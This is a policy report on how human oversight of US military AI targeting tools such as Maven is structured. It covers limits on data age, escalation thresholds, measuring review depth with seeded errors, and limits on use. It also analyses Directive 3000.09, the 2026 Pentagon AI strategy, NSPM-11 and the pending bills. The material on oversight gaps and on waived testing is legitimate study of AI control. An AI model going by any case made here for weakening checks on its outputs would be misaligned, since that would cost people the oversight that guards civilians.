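# Safeguards for military AI: data age, escalation thresholds, depth of human review and limits on use

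## How AI enters military decisions, and the four kinds of safeguard

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action to people, but does not fire weapons. Armed forces have used decision-support software since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how the early programs followed decision trees that engineers wrote by hand. Current systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, and can pick out tanks in a live video feed or search intercepted phone calls for useful intelligence. Israel has used two such systems, Lavender and Gospel, to rank people and buildings as possible targets. The United States relied on another, the Maven Smart System, in its 2026 air and missile campaign against Iran.

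Both governments say that a person makes the final decision to strike. Four kinds of safeguard aim to make that decision meaningful. They limit how old the data behind a recommendation may be, set when a case must go to a higher authority, measure whether people actually review the recommendations, and restrict which tasks a model's output may be used for.

### From sensor data to an approved strike

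The standard public account of how US forces choose targets is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which describes a cycle of six phases: the commander sets objectives and guidance; staff develop and prioritise targets; they match targets with suitable weapons; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the mission; and analysts assess the damage. Some of this work runs in parallel, and the results of one round shape the next. Some details may have changed, because the Pentagon approved a newer doctrine in April 2026 without releasing it, according to SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a company blog post relaying a Bloomberg report.

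*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, works through a hypothetical case in which an enemy may be hiding military vehicles in a walled compound. The case fits the doctrine closely enough to follow from start to finish.

Before anyone has noticed the compound, the commander issues guidance that sets out which kinds of target matter most, what counts as adequate identification, and who may approve what. Any ranking that software later produces is only as good as these priorities.

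Intelligence analysts come next, and the software changes their work most. They would otherwise go through satellite pictures, intercepts and field reports and piece the evidence together themselves. An analyst using the software asks for targets in an area, and the system combines intercepted talk between enemy commanders, an image of concealed vehicles, and social media posts from people nearby who have noticed unusual military movement. A compound then appears on a ranked list with a confidence level, its sources and a collateral damage estimate, which is a pre-strike forecast of harm to civilians and civilian buildings. The analyst still has to do target vetting, which means checking that the intelligence behind the target is accurate before anyone approves a strike. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) summarises a 2016 manual in which the Joint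 Chiefs warned, in bold type, that careless target development can do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

If the compound passes vetting, the air, land or naval component that wants it struck nominates it for the joint target list. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, which are the force's orders on when it may use violence. The software influences this advice indirectly, through the site description and damage estimate the lawyer reads. A targeting analyst then asks for strike options, and the system pairs available aircraft with munitions to find combinations that reduce the risk to civilians and friendly forces.

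In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officers say that human reviewers check targets planned in advance again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, the reviewers can request a computer-vision check that compares older and newer satellite images of the site almost pixel by pixel. The commander approves the strike, and the unit that will fly it plans the details.

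Now suppose new intelligence suggests that the vehicles are about to leave. The analyst asks for new options that use only aircraft already in the area. The system returns one, which uses a munition with a larger blast radius, along with a revised damage estimate. The analyst, the lawyer and the commander must weigh the chance that the vehicles escape against the added danger to people nearby. They have the same legal duties as the day before, but far less time to carry them out.

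Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that in all these uses the software shapes the decision before the human enters it, because the commander chooses among options that a machine has assembled. Commanders at this level rarely work from raw intercepts, so this was already partly true when staff officers wrote the options by hand. Their stronger argument is that recommendations can arrive faster and in greater numbers than people under time pressure can independently verify, and that an analyst who did not do the underlying synthesis has less to check it against.

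### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

US doctrine separates deliberate targeting from dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting is for targets that planners know about and schedule or hold ready in advance. Dynamic targeting is for targets that turn up too late to be included in the plan or that nobody expected, and it usually belongs to the current 24 hours of operations. Deliberate targets are often fixed, such as bases, bridges and factories, but timing decides the category. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* explicitly warns against equating deliberate with fixed and dynamic with mobile. Planners can schedule strikes on most mobile targets, and a building can become a dynamic target if a senior enemy officer walks into it that afternoon.

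Targets already on file and newly found targets tend to lead to different errors. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list that the United States has built up over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Entries on that list have had plenty of time to be reviewed, but also to go out of date. When a drone spotted a convoy ten minutes ago, the information is new, but hardly anyone has had a chance to question it. Albergotti reports that the military's AI has so far helped mostly with unknown or moving targets and much less with static ones already on file. If so, AI has checked the old lists less than their size would justify.

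### The Maven Smart System

Maven began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to use computer vision to sort through drone footage. The data-analysis company Palantir has since developed it into the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to fuse intelligence and plan strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the system's functions at a Palantir conference in March 2026. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other feeds into a single picture, where commanders once had to consult eight or nine separate systems. It identifies the friendly unit best placed to hit a given target and generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. A user can go from spotting a target to ordering a strike package by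 clicking on one screen, which, according to Albergotti, cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

Contractors added Anthropic's model Claude to Maven in late 2024, but accounts differ on what it contributes. Albergotti says it scans and summarises relevant documents for the rest of the system. According to Klare, commanders can ask the combined system for lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, have them ranked by strategic importance, and get new lists within minutes of receiving damage reports. Speaking of the Pentagon's classified systems more broadly, a defense official described ranking as something the military *might* do, with people vetting the result, in the Genetic Literacy Project's excerpt *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026). Summarising is therefore the better-attested use, but ranking matters more for oversight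 because the order of a list affects what people focus on even when they read every line. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over permitted uses and turned to OpenAI and others.

Use of Maven grew quickly during the war. About 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by 22 September, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense quoted in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Stanley said at the same event that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Neither figure separates targets the software proposed from those that came from older lists. The user count also includes people who have no part in strikes, since the Pentagon has been extending access to every command and to the National Guard Bureau. In March the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered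 Maven's conversion into a program of record, an established program with its own place in the defense budget.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers, and what it leaves out

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which was first issued in November 2012 and whose current version dates from 2023. Its best-known clause requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

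This is a rule about design, and it does not require a human to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 update, told reporters that it prohibited no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The glossary does not define "appropriate", so the word takes its meaning from the requirements around it. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. Those who use it must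 follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

These rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain supervised defences, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles over a base, are exempt from this senior review. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or autonomous or semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems".

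That last exclusion matters for software like Maven, which makes recommendations and leaves the firing to others. Under the directive's definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon may cue possible targets to an operator and prioritise the ones selected. If a separate program on an analyst's screen performs those same functions and people relay the result to a pilot, the directive, on a plain reading, no longer applies. Commanders are still legally responsible for the strikes they order, and the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles call for systems that personnel can understand, audit and switch off. But ABC 17 News noted, in a report on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's assurance to senators that "humans make decisions", that beyond the responsibility of commanders the law sets no explicit limits on where in the process a force may use AI.

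Critics propose different ways to close the gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would add decision-support systems to the directive, make a named person accountable for each engagement, and require human review of each AI-generated target at every stage. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, would widen the term "autonomous weapon system" to include software that selects targets and commands the weapons that engage them. Their test still depends on whether the software can act without further human intervention. Read strictly, it would cover a future version of Maven that launches strikes itself, but not the present one, which requires a person to click first.

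On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the order as part of a wider push to speed up military AI and reverse Biden-era oversight requirements. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the order, worried that a hurried rewrite would compress testing or curtail human judgment. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December no new version had been publicly reported, though the Pentagon could have finished one without announcing it. The January 2023 text therefore remains the latest public one. The Pentagon's public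 work on autonomy had focused on organisation. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, schedules a new command for drones and robotics to begin operating by October 2027.

### The four safeguards

Each of the four safeguards acts at a different stage of the process that could lead to a strike on the compound. The examples below are illustrative unless a source is named.

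Limits on data age concern data freshness, or how recently someone checked the information behind an output against current conditions. A database can easily show the date a user last copied or opened the file while everyone assumes it is the date of the last check. A simple limit would bar any building from the strike list unless an analyst had checked it against imagery from the past 30 days. The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 made these limits the most discussed of the four kinds of safeguard.

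An escalation threshold is a preset point at which a case must go to a higher authority or a fuller review. US forces already have some; Air Force doctrine, for example, treats a target as "sensitive" when the expected harm to civilians, property or the environment exceeds a national-level notification threshold. A local threshold might require a unit's commander to refer a strike to the commander of the whole campaign when the collateral damage estimate exceeds a set number of deaths.

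The word "escalation" has a second meaning in this field that is easy to confuse with the first. Conflict escalation is a move that makes a conflict larger or more violent. Rosen and Anderson-Samways use this meaning when they list "escalation risk" among the ways a decision-support system can fail. If a model recommends bombing an enemy's capital, it is recommending conflict escalation. A rule that only the president may approve such a strike is an escalation threshold, and its purpose may well be to prevent conflict escalation.

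Review depth measures how much independent checking a person does before accepting an AI output, and how many errors that checking catches. It matters because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A signature on a form doesn't show whether the reviewer studied the target for an hour or just clicked through. Seeded errors can help measure the difference. Trainers place known mistakes among real cases, say 10 false targets in a batch of 200, and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject four, they have missed 60 per cent of the seeded errors.

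Limits on use determine what a model's outputs may be used for. A force could, for instance, let a language model summarise intelligence reports but forbid it to put names or places on a target list. One reason to draw the line there, according to Wood and colleagues, is that software that nominates targets lets people hand over the gravest part of the decision, while software that processes intelligence need not. They note in a footnote, however, that both kinds of system can make the same mistake. A summary that wrongly describes a compound as a vehicle depot can lead an analyst who trusts it to add the compound to the target list, just as a mistaken ranking could.

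## The view that speed protects, and that existing law and command are enough

The people who run the US military's AI programs want fewer restrictions on adopting AI. They argue that a slower force loses and that delay also gets people killed. In their view, the law of war already binds commanders and a person already makes every final decision, so new limits would mostly add delay.

### Two arguments for speed

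Officials use "speed" to mean both how fast a force adopts new software and how fast it can go from spotting a target to striking it. An argument for one does not necessarily support the other.

The argument for fast adoption is based on competition with rivals. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* that "speed defines victory in the AI era." Lee (2026), in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators in April that "we absolutely have to stay ahead." Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI strategist who helped design current policy, told Lee that the United States leads in performance, but that Russia is willing to introduce AI faster because it worries much less about civilian casualties and friendly fire. This is an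 awkward reason to hurry, because part of Russia's pace comes from accepting deaths that American officials say they want to prevent. To keep up without doing the same, the Pentagon has to distinguish delays that protect people from those that are just paperwork.

In a video of 11 March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said AI tools turn work that took hours or days into seconds, and let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". At least seven American troops had died by then, some of them in an Iranian drone attack in Kuwait, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). If an analyst finds a drone launcher an hour sooner, forces may be able to destroy it before it fires. Harding's *AI at war in Iran* quotes Thomas Withington of RUSI, a London defence think tank, making a similar point about people being tracked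 by their phone signals. He said there is only ever a "finite window" in which to hit them, and that AI "pays huge dividends" there.

Fast targeting might also protect civilians. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) states that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", but it gives no figures. The claim is plausible because a planner who can compare 20 combinations of aircraft and munitions in a minute is more likely to find one with a small blast.

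These are good arguments for processing information quickly when a target is about to move or fire. They are much weaker when the target is a bunker that has stood in the same place for 20 years, because another day of checking usually does little harm. They also don't justify using a model released last month in a targeting system.

### Existing law and the final human decision

The legal argument is that a new statute would repeat duties commanders already have, because the law of war applies to people, whatever tools they use. A commander must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not order an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive, whether the target came from a scout or from software. Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* notes that Directive 3000.09 restates the duty to follow the law of war for anyone who authorises, directs or operates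 autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. The targeting process also already includes target vetting and legal advice.

Allen told Lee he believes the present system protects effectively against misuse, pointing to the extra technical and procedural scrutiny that current policy requires for offensive autonomous weapons. That scrutiny does not extend to decision-support software such as Maven, so his argument is weaker for target lists than for weapons.

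Officials offer a final human decision as the safeguard for the lists. Cooper said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and President Trump told *Time* that he would not let AI make lethal decisions. These statements describe practice, but Defense Department policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision, and the revised directive does not require a person to approve every shot. A future secretary could therefore change the practice without repealing anything. Critics also doubt that human approval is enough, and witnesses told Congress in September that it may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

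Command also depends on having staff to find errors before a strike, and a commander can be fully accountable in law without them. At a hearing on 30 April, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Hegseth why he had made a 90 per cent cut to the division that helps forces avoid hitting civilians. PBS's *Hegseth and Caine face 2nd day of questioning on defense budget* reports that he replied by citing an "ironclad commitment" to go further than other countries in protecting civilians. He told another senator that the Pentagon had "every resource necessary". If Gillibrand's figure is right, Hegseth should have told the senators who now does that work.

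Lawmakers can favor speed and still want a statute. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would write human judgment and responsibility into a legal framework while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### The January strategy

Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, sets out to become an "AI-first" force. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define "imperfect alignment", but in AI research it would normally mean that a model does not reliably do what its developers or users intend.

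In the strategy's 30-day rule, Hegseth directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with AI companies so that the latest models can reach users within 30 days of public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The rule requires the department to be able to field a new model in that time, but it does not order every headquarters to switch to each new model.

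The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of barriers to remove includes those in data sharing, security authorisations, contracting, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks", so a slow approval counts as a danger to the force.

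This argument has some merit, because some of the delays are absurd for software that changes every few months. But the board's waiver power is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing rules are enough. Although the board cannot waive the law of war, Directive 3000.09 is department policy, and the strategy does not exempt it from waiver. On a plain reading, the board could waive the testing requirements that give Allen his confidence.

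The strategy would bring AI further into targeting. One of its seven "pace-setting projects", Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). Project leaders report monthly on how fast they deploy and how quickly operations run. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". Officials could count wrongly identified targets under mission impact, but Hegseth does not ask them to, and the strategy's public text does not mention the law of war or harm to civilians.

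### Memorandum 11

Trump's memorandum of 5 June, which replaced a Biden-era one, gives more room to testing. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and remove unnecessary barriers. It does not repeat the 30-day rule, but it gives agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures to get new models quickly.

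Assurance means that AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and must operate within the law. The memorandum requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and it requires agencies to make sure that no company can switch off or degrade a system that troops depend on. It evidently treats rapid fielding and rigorous testing as compatible.

The accountability pillar prohibits using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, protects Americans' privacy and civil liberties, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for meeting "these obligations". It adds nothing specific about accountability for a mistaken strike, for which the administration relies on existing law and the existing chain of command.

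### Twenty people against two thousand

The main staffing evidence for Maven comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which developed its version of the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from Operation Iraqi Freedom, which began in 2003. That earlier cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history, had more than 2,000 staff, while the corps' cell had about 20.

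Nobody ran the two cells side by side. Between June 2023 and February 2024, Probasco's team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, whose quotations are unattributed in the brief to protect their privacy. The team also watched one development exercise and read press reports and contract records. It was studying how the corps managed to build the software, and the brief does not state which performance measure the two cells shared, how many targets each handled or how many they got right.

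Scarlet Dragon is also an exercise that begins with simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets, while the Iraq cell worked in a real war. The two staff counts may not cover the same jobs, either. At least 21 companies helped build the system, and their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. If the figure of 20 excludes those engineers, the reduction in staff is smaller than a hundredfold. It could still be very large, because the software highlights images for analysts and passes requests along a chain that people previously ran by hand.

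A small cell can be fast and still make more mistakes. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite evaluations in the same corps, as of 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. They know of no newer public test data, so Maven may have caught up since. Defenders can fairly reply that people review what the software highlights, but there is no published figure for how well people and software perform together.

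Army leaders hope units will work much faster, making 1,000 good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If a cell of 20 people made that many, and each decision needed one person's attention, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Probasco's brief offers some support for trusting the people in command. Soldiers noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. But this program tested constantly. The corps worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, and a separate company ran continuous evaluation. So the best example of fast adoption included the kind of testing that the January strategy lists as a possible blocker.

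Contractors told Probasco's team that the short cycles and flexible contracts were highlights of the work, and some said they had worked at a loss or before a contract was final. Probasco takes this as evidence that they were not "only in it for the money". The mission clearly mattered to many of them, but a company can also accept an early loss in the hope of earning more later. According to Harper, the Pentagon raised the ceiling on the Maven contract above $1 billion in 2025.

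### Who will do the testing?

Jordan Kane, a fellow at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, agree with much of the case for speed. They think many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago. But they object that Memorandum 11 makes assurance a pillar without naming an office to carry it out or directing any money to it.

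Two offices could do the job, but Kane and Chaudhry argue that neither has the capacity. The Responsible AI office began to build clearer testing procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff to buyouts and a return-to-office order. Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation roughly in half in May 2025, and that office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The pace-setting projects in the Pentagon's push for speed also missed their July deadline for first demonstrations.

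The memorandum does name responsible officials, which answers part of this criticism. It gives the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days, until early October, to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance. By the same deadline, the defense secretary, acting through the NSA director, and the intelligence director must submit standard testing methods. Kane and Chaudhry are also wrong to say that the memorandum mandates deployment within a month, a deadline that comes from the January strategy. They call the order for testing methods the right priority, but "aspirational" until Congress, which alone can appropriate money, pays for it.

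A narrower version of their criticism still holds. The memorandum assigns the job of writing a test method, but not the much larger job of running the test on every new model. The joint strategy is supposed to set "baseline AI security practices", which protect a system against leaks, tampering and outages, but a model could meet them all and still mistake a fuel truck for a missile launcher.

Congress has already legislated on some of this in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which authorised a testing sandbox, a cross-functional evaluation team and a governance subcommittee to clarify who is responsible for AI oversight. By August the deadlines for all three had passed and, according to Kane and Chaudhry, none existed. Anyone who argues that existing law is enough has to account for the parts the Pentagon has not carried out.

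Kane and Chaudhry would speed up security accreditation, which checks whether software endangers the network it runs on. Accreditation can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the approved version is often obsolete, so they would grant provisional approval and monitor the system continuously. They would still require capability evaluation, which tests whether a system does what its vendor claims, before any model enters a targeting cell. This is better than waiving tests in general or defending every existing procedure, because it removes most of the delay that officials complain about.

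They also argue that testing would speed adoption, because operators refuse tools they do not trust. This fits the soldiers in Probasco's brief, who were sceptical until they had used the system. It fits Maven's growth in 2026 less well, because the number of users doubled in under nine months without any newer public accuracy figures. This suggests that distrust will not reliably keep an untested system out of use.

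## The view that human decision must be fixed in binding law

The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite it without the approval of Congress. People who want binding law see this as the main weakness of current policy. They also object that a person who only confirms what the software proposes protects nobody. Any statute would largely solve the first problem, because only another act of Congress could undo it. Whether it solved the second would depend on its wording, and the bills of 2026 differ widely on that.

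### The case for a statute

The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute. As long as human approval of strikes rests on policy or habit, the board or a future secretary can drop it at any time. If it were part of title 10 of the United States Code, which governs the armed forces, an administration would have to win public votes in both chambers of Congress before dropping it.

Most, but not all, of the lawmakers behind the 2026 bills are Democrats. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* reports that Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett introduced the main House bill on 17 July. In the Senate, the Republican majority on the Armed Services Committee accepted a Democratic text on human responsibility for its draft of the annual defense bill, according to Liang.

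In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) grants that there is a "serious case" for autonomy in military systems, largely because of its speed. But it wants policymakers to give the technology immediate attention as it moves into ground operations and cities. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked all governments for a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed to target people, and restrict the rest.

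The concern about empty confirmation is strongest for decision-support systems. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) questions whether people have meaningful control if they approve a system's final output without examining the data and assumptions behind it. It also cites a sworn declaration from June 2026 by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer about the opening of the Iran war. According to the declaration, a version of xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes. The average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given target, since many people worked in parallel and planners had probably vetted some of the targets before the war. But the pace explains why some lawmakers want more than formal human approval.

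### The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, clause by clause

Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs introduced the four-page *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its general rule is that any use of force involving an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system" must be "subject to human command responsibility".

The second category could cover Maven, but the bill never defines that category. The bill does borrow a definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 statute that includes machines that make recommendations, so on a natural reading it covers software that recommends targets. However, the heading of the new section refers to AI-enabled *weapons* systems, which would give Pentagon lawyers an argument for leaving Maven out.

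The bill would require the defense secretary to set up procedures that identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating a use of force. These could be three different people. After a bad strike, investigators would start with the names of those responsible. Otherwise, they might find a chain of people who had each relied on the one before. The bill creates no new penalty and does not require anyone to keep the names on file.

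**Human approval of lethal use.** This clause covers decisions to put such a system to an "intentionally lethal" use, and requires procedures that provide "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The word "or" weakens the clause considerably, because oversight can mean watching a system, ready to switch it off. The Pentagon could therefore comply without anyone approving individual strikes. The clause also applies to the decision to *use the system*, so a commander's single decision to switch on an autonomous weapon for the night might satisfy it, however many targets the weapon then engaged. And a strike on a warehouse believed to be empty is arguably not "intentionally lethal", even if it kills someone inside.

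For five years after enactment, a commander or operator must check every target against "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". The requirement applies to every use of force the bill covers, including the strike on the warehouse. It is the bill's most demanding clause and the only one that specifies what the person must do before agreeing. The bill gives no reason for the five-year limit. Perhaps its sponsors expect testing to have improved by then.

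None of this applies to US missile defense systems, or to other defenses that stop missiles, munitions or other weapons used against the United States or its forces. A gun that shoots down drones over an American base is exempt, but the same gun protecting an ally's troops might not be, unless it counts as a missile defense system. An air strike on a launcher that is about to fire is not exempt.

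The new duties would add to Directive 3000.09 or any successor, so they would remain in force if the Pentagon weakened the directive. The bill has no waiver clause. Within a year the secretary must tell Congress what procedures exist and how far they have "prevented or delayed" the use of force. That report would not show how many wrong targets the procedures caught, which Congress would also need to know to decide whether to renew the second-source rule.

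### What counts as a source other than AI

Some second sources are easy to identify. Suppose Maven flags the walled compound in the earlier example as a possible vehicle depot. A soldier who has watched trucks drive in is a second source, and so is a linguist who listens to the original intercepted call. An analyst who finds the vehicles in a recent satellite image without the software's labels would probably count too.

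The case is harder if that image is the one the software used. It came from a camera, so AI did not generate it, but it is not clearly "secondary". An analyst looking at it afresh could catch a shadow the software misread, but not a convincing decoy, which would fool the analyst too.

The wording could also allow a second AI model to serve as the "secondary source", if "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence" describes only the word "data". The sponsors evidently did not intend this, and Axios describes the clause as requiring a non-AI source. But even on the stricter reading, "not exclusively" allows material produced partly by AI, such as a summary that a model wrote and in which an officer corrected two sentences.

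Even if this phrase were better drafted, the clause would still test where information came from and ignore its age. A database entry that an analyst typed ten years ago is not AI output, so an officer could check the compound against it, find the words "vehicle depot" and comply with the law, even if a clinic had since moved in. This gap is serious, because reporting after the strike on the school in Minab pointed to outdated intelligence as the likely cause. A better clause would require a recently checked source that does not depend on the data behind the recommendation.

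### The Senate bills and the defense authorization bill

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act sets up oversight for military AI in general. Just Security highlights the bill's rule that uncertain or anomalous outputs must go to a further human review. This escalation threshold depends on the software signaling uncertainty, so it would miss a wrong output to which the software assigns high confidence. The bill also requires documentation and audits for high-consequence uses, and lets the Pentagon delay notifying Congress about some of them when disclosure could endanger national security.

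Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act relies almost entirely on three bans: on AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, on certain domestic surveillance, and on lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The secretary could waive the last ban in "extraordinary circumstances", but only if the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of trained people doing the same job. That is a sensible test, and Maven would have failed it on its published figures. Human analysts did much better in the early tests mentioned above, and Just Security adds that Maven's accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. But the test does not apply to Maven, because a person approves the strikes.

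The National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense policy bill, matters more than any of these because Congress has passed one every year since 1961. Section 1647 of the Senate version covers both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. Commanders and operators would have to be able to supervise, intervene in or terminate a system's use of force, and to understand the context in which it operates. Senator Mark Kelly pressed for this idea of "ultimate human responsibility" (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The section would also require training in how to question and override outputs, and a repository of failures. It includes Slotkin's three bans without the waiver. According to Liang, systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The committee left out Gillibrand's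 proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

The House version is less detailed, but its Section 1524 has the clearest language on decision support. It orders the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on the use of force. That wording covers Maven, regardless of who makes the final selection. But the Pentagon would write the rules. Congress would only fix the topics they must cover, such as auditability and human intervention, and a later defense secretary could make the rule on each topic very weak.

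As Just Security describes them, neither version includes Beyer's second-source rule. The Senate bills also do not systematically require an assessment of likely civilian harm before the Pentagon deploys a system.

| Proposal | Does it reach software that recommends targets? | Main safeguard | Exceptions | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Probably, but the key term is undefined | Named commander, oversight or approval, second source for five years | Missile defense and similar systems | Introduced 17 July; no reported vote |
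| Gillibrand bill | Yes, as part of military AI generally | Further review of uncertain outputs, audits | Delayed notice to Congress in some cases | No reported vote as a separate bill |
| Slotkin bill | Mostly not | Three bans | Waiver for autonomous weapons | No reported vote as a separate bill; the Senate defense bill took up its bans |
| Senate defense bill | Yes, if used in targeting | Power to supervise and stop, training, records | No waiver of the three bans | Replaced by a negotiated text |
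| House defense bill | Yes, explicitly | Orders a wider Directive 3000.09 | Left to the Pentagon | Replaced by a negotiated text |

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), and the Senate committee finished its version on 10 June. The full House had passed its bill by mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares that bill with the Senate committee's text. On 8 December the House committee released the 4,110-page final text, titled the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

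That text was not yet law when Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reported that the House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day and that the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a stopgap to fund the government past that Friday. Negotiators can drop or rewrite provisions from either chamber, so the earlier versions indicate what lawmakers wanted, but not what will bind the Pentagon. Separate bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

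### The IAPS memo

In their memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Rosen and Anderson-Samways agree with the lawmakers about the problem. But their main recommendation is to rewrite Directive 3000.09, a change that a later secretary could reverse. Their list is therefore best read as provisions that a statute might include.

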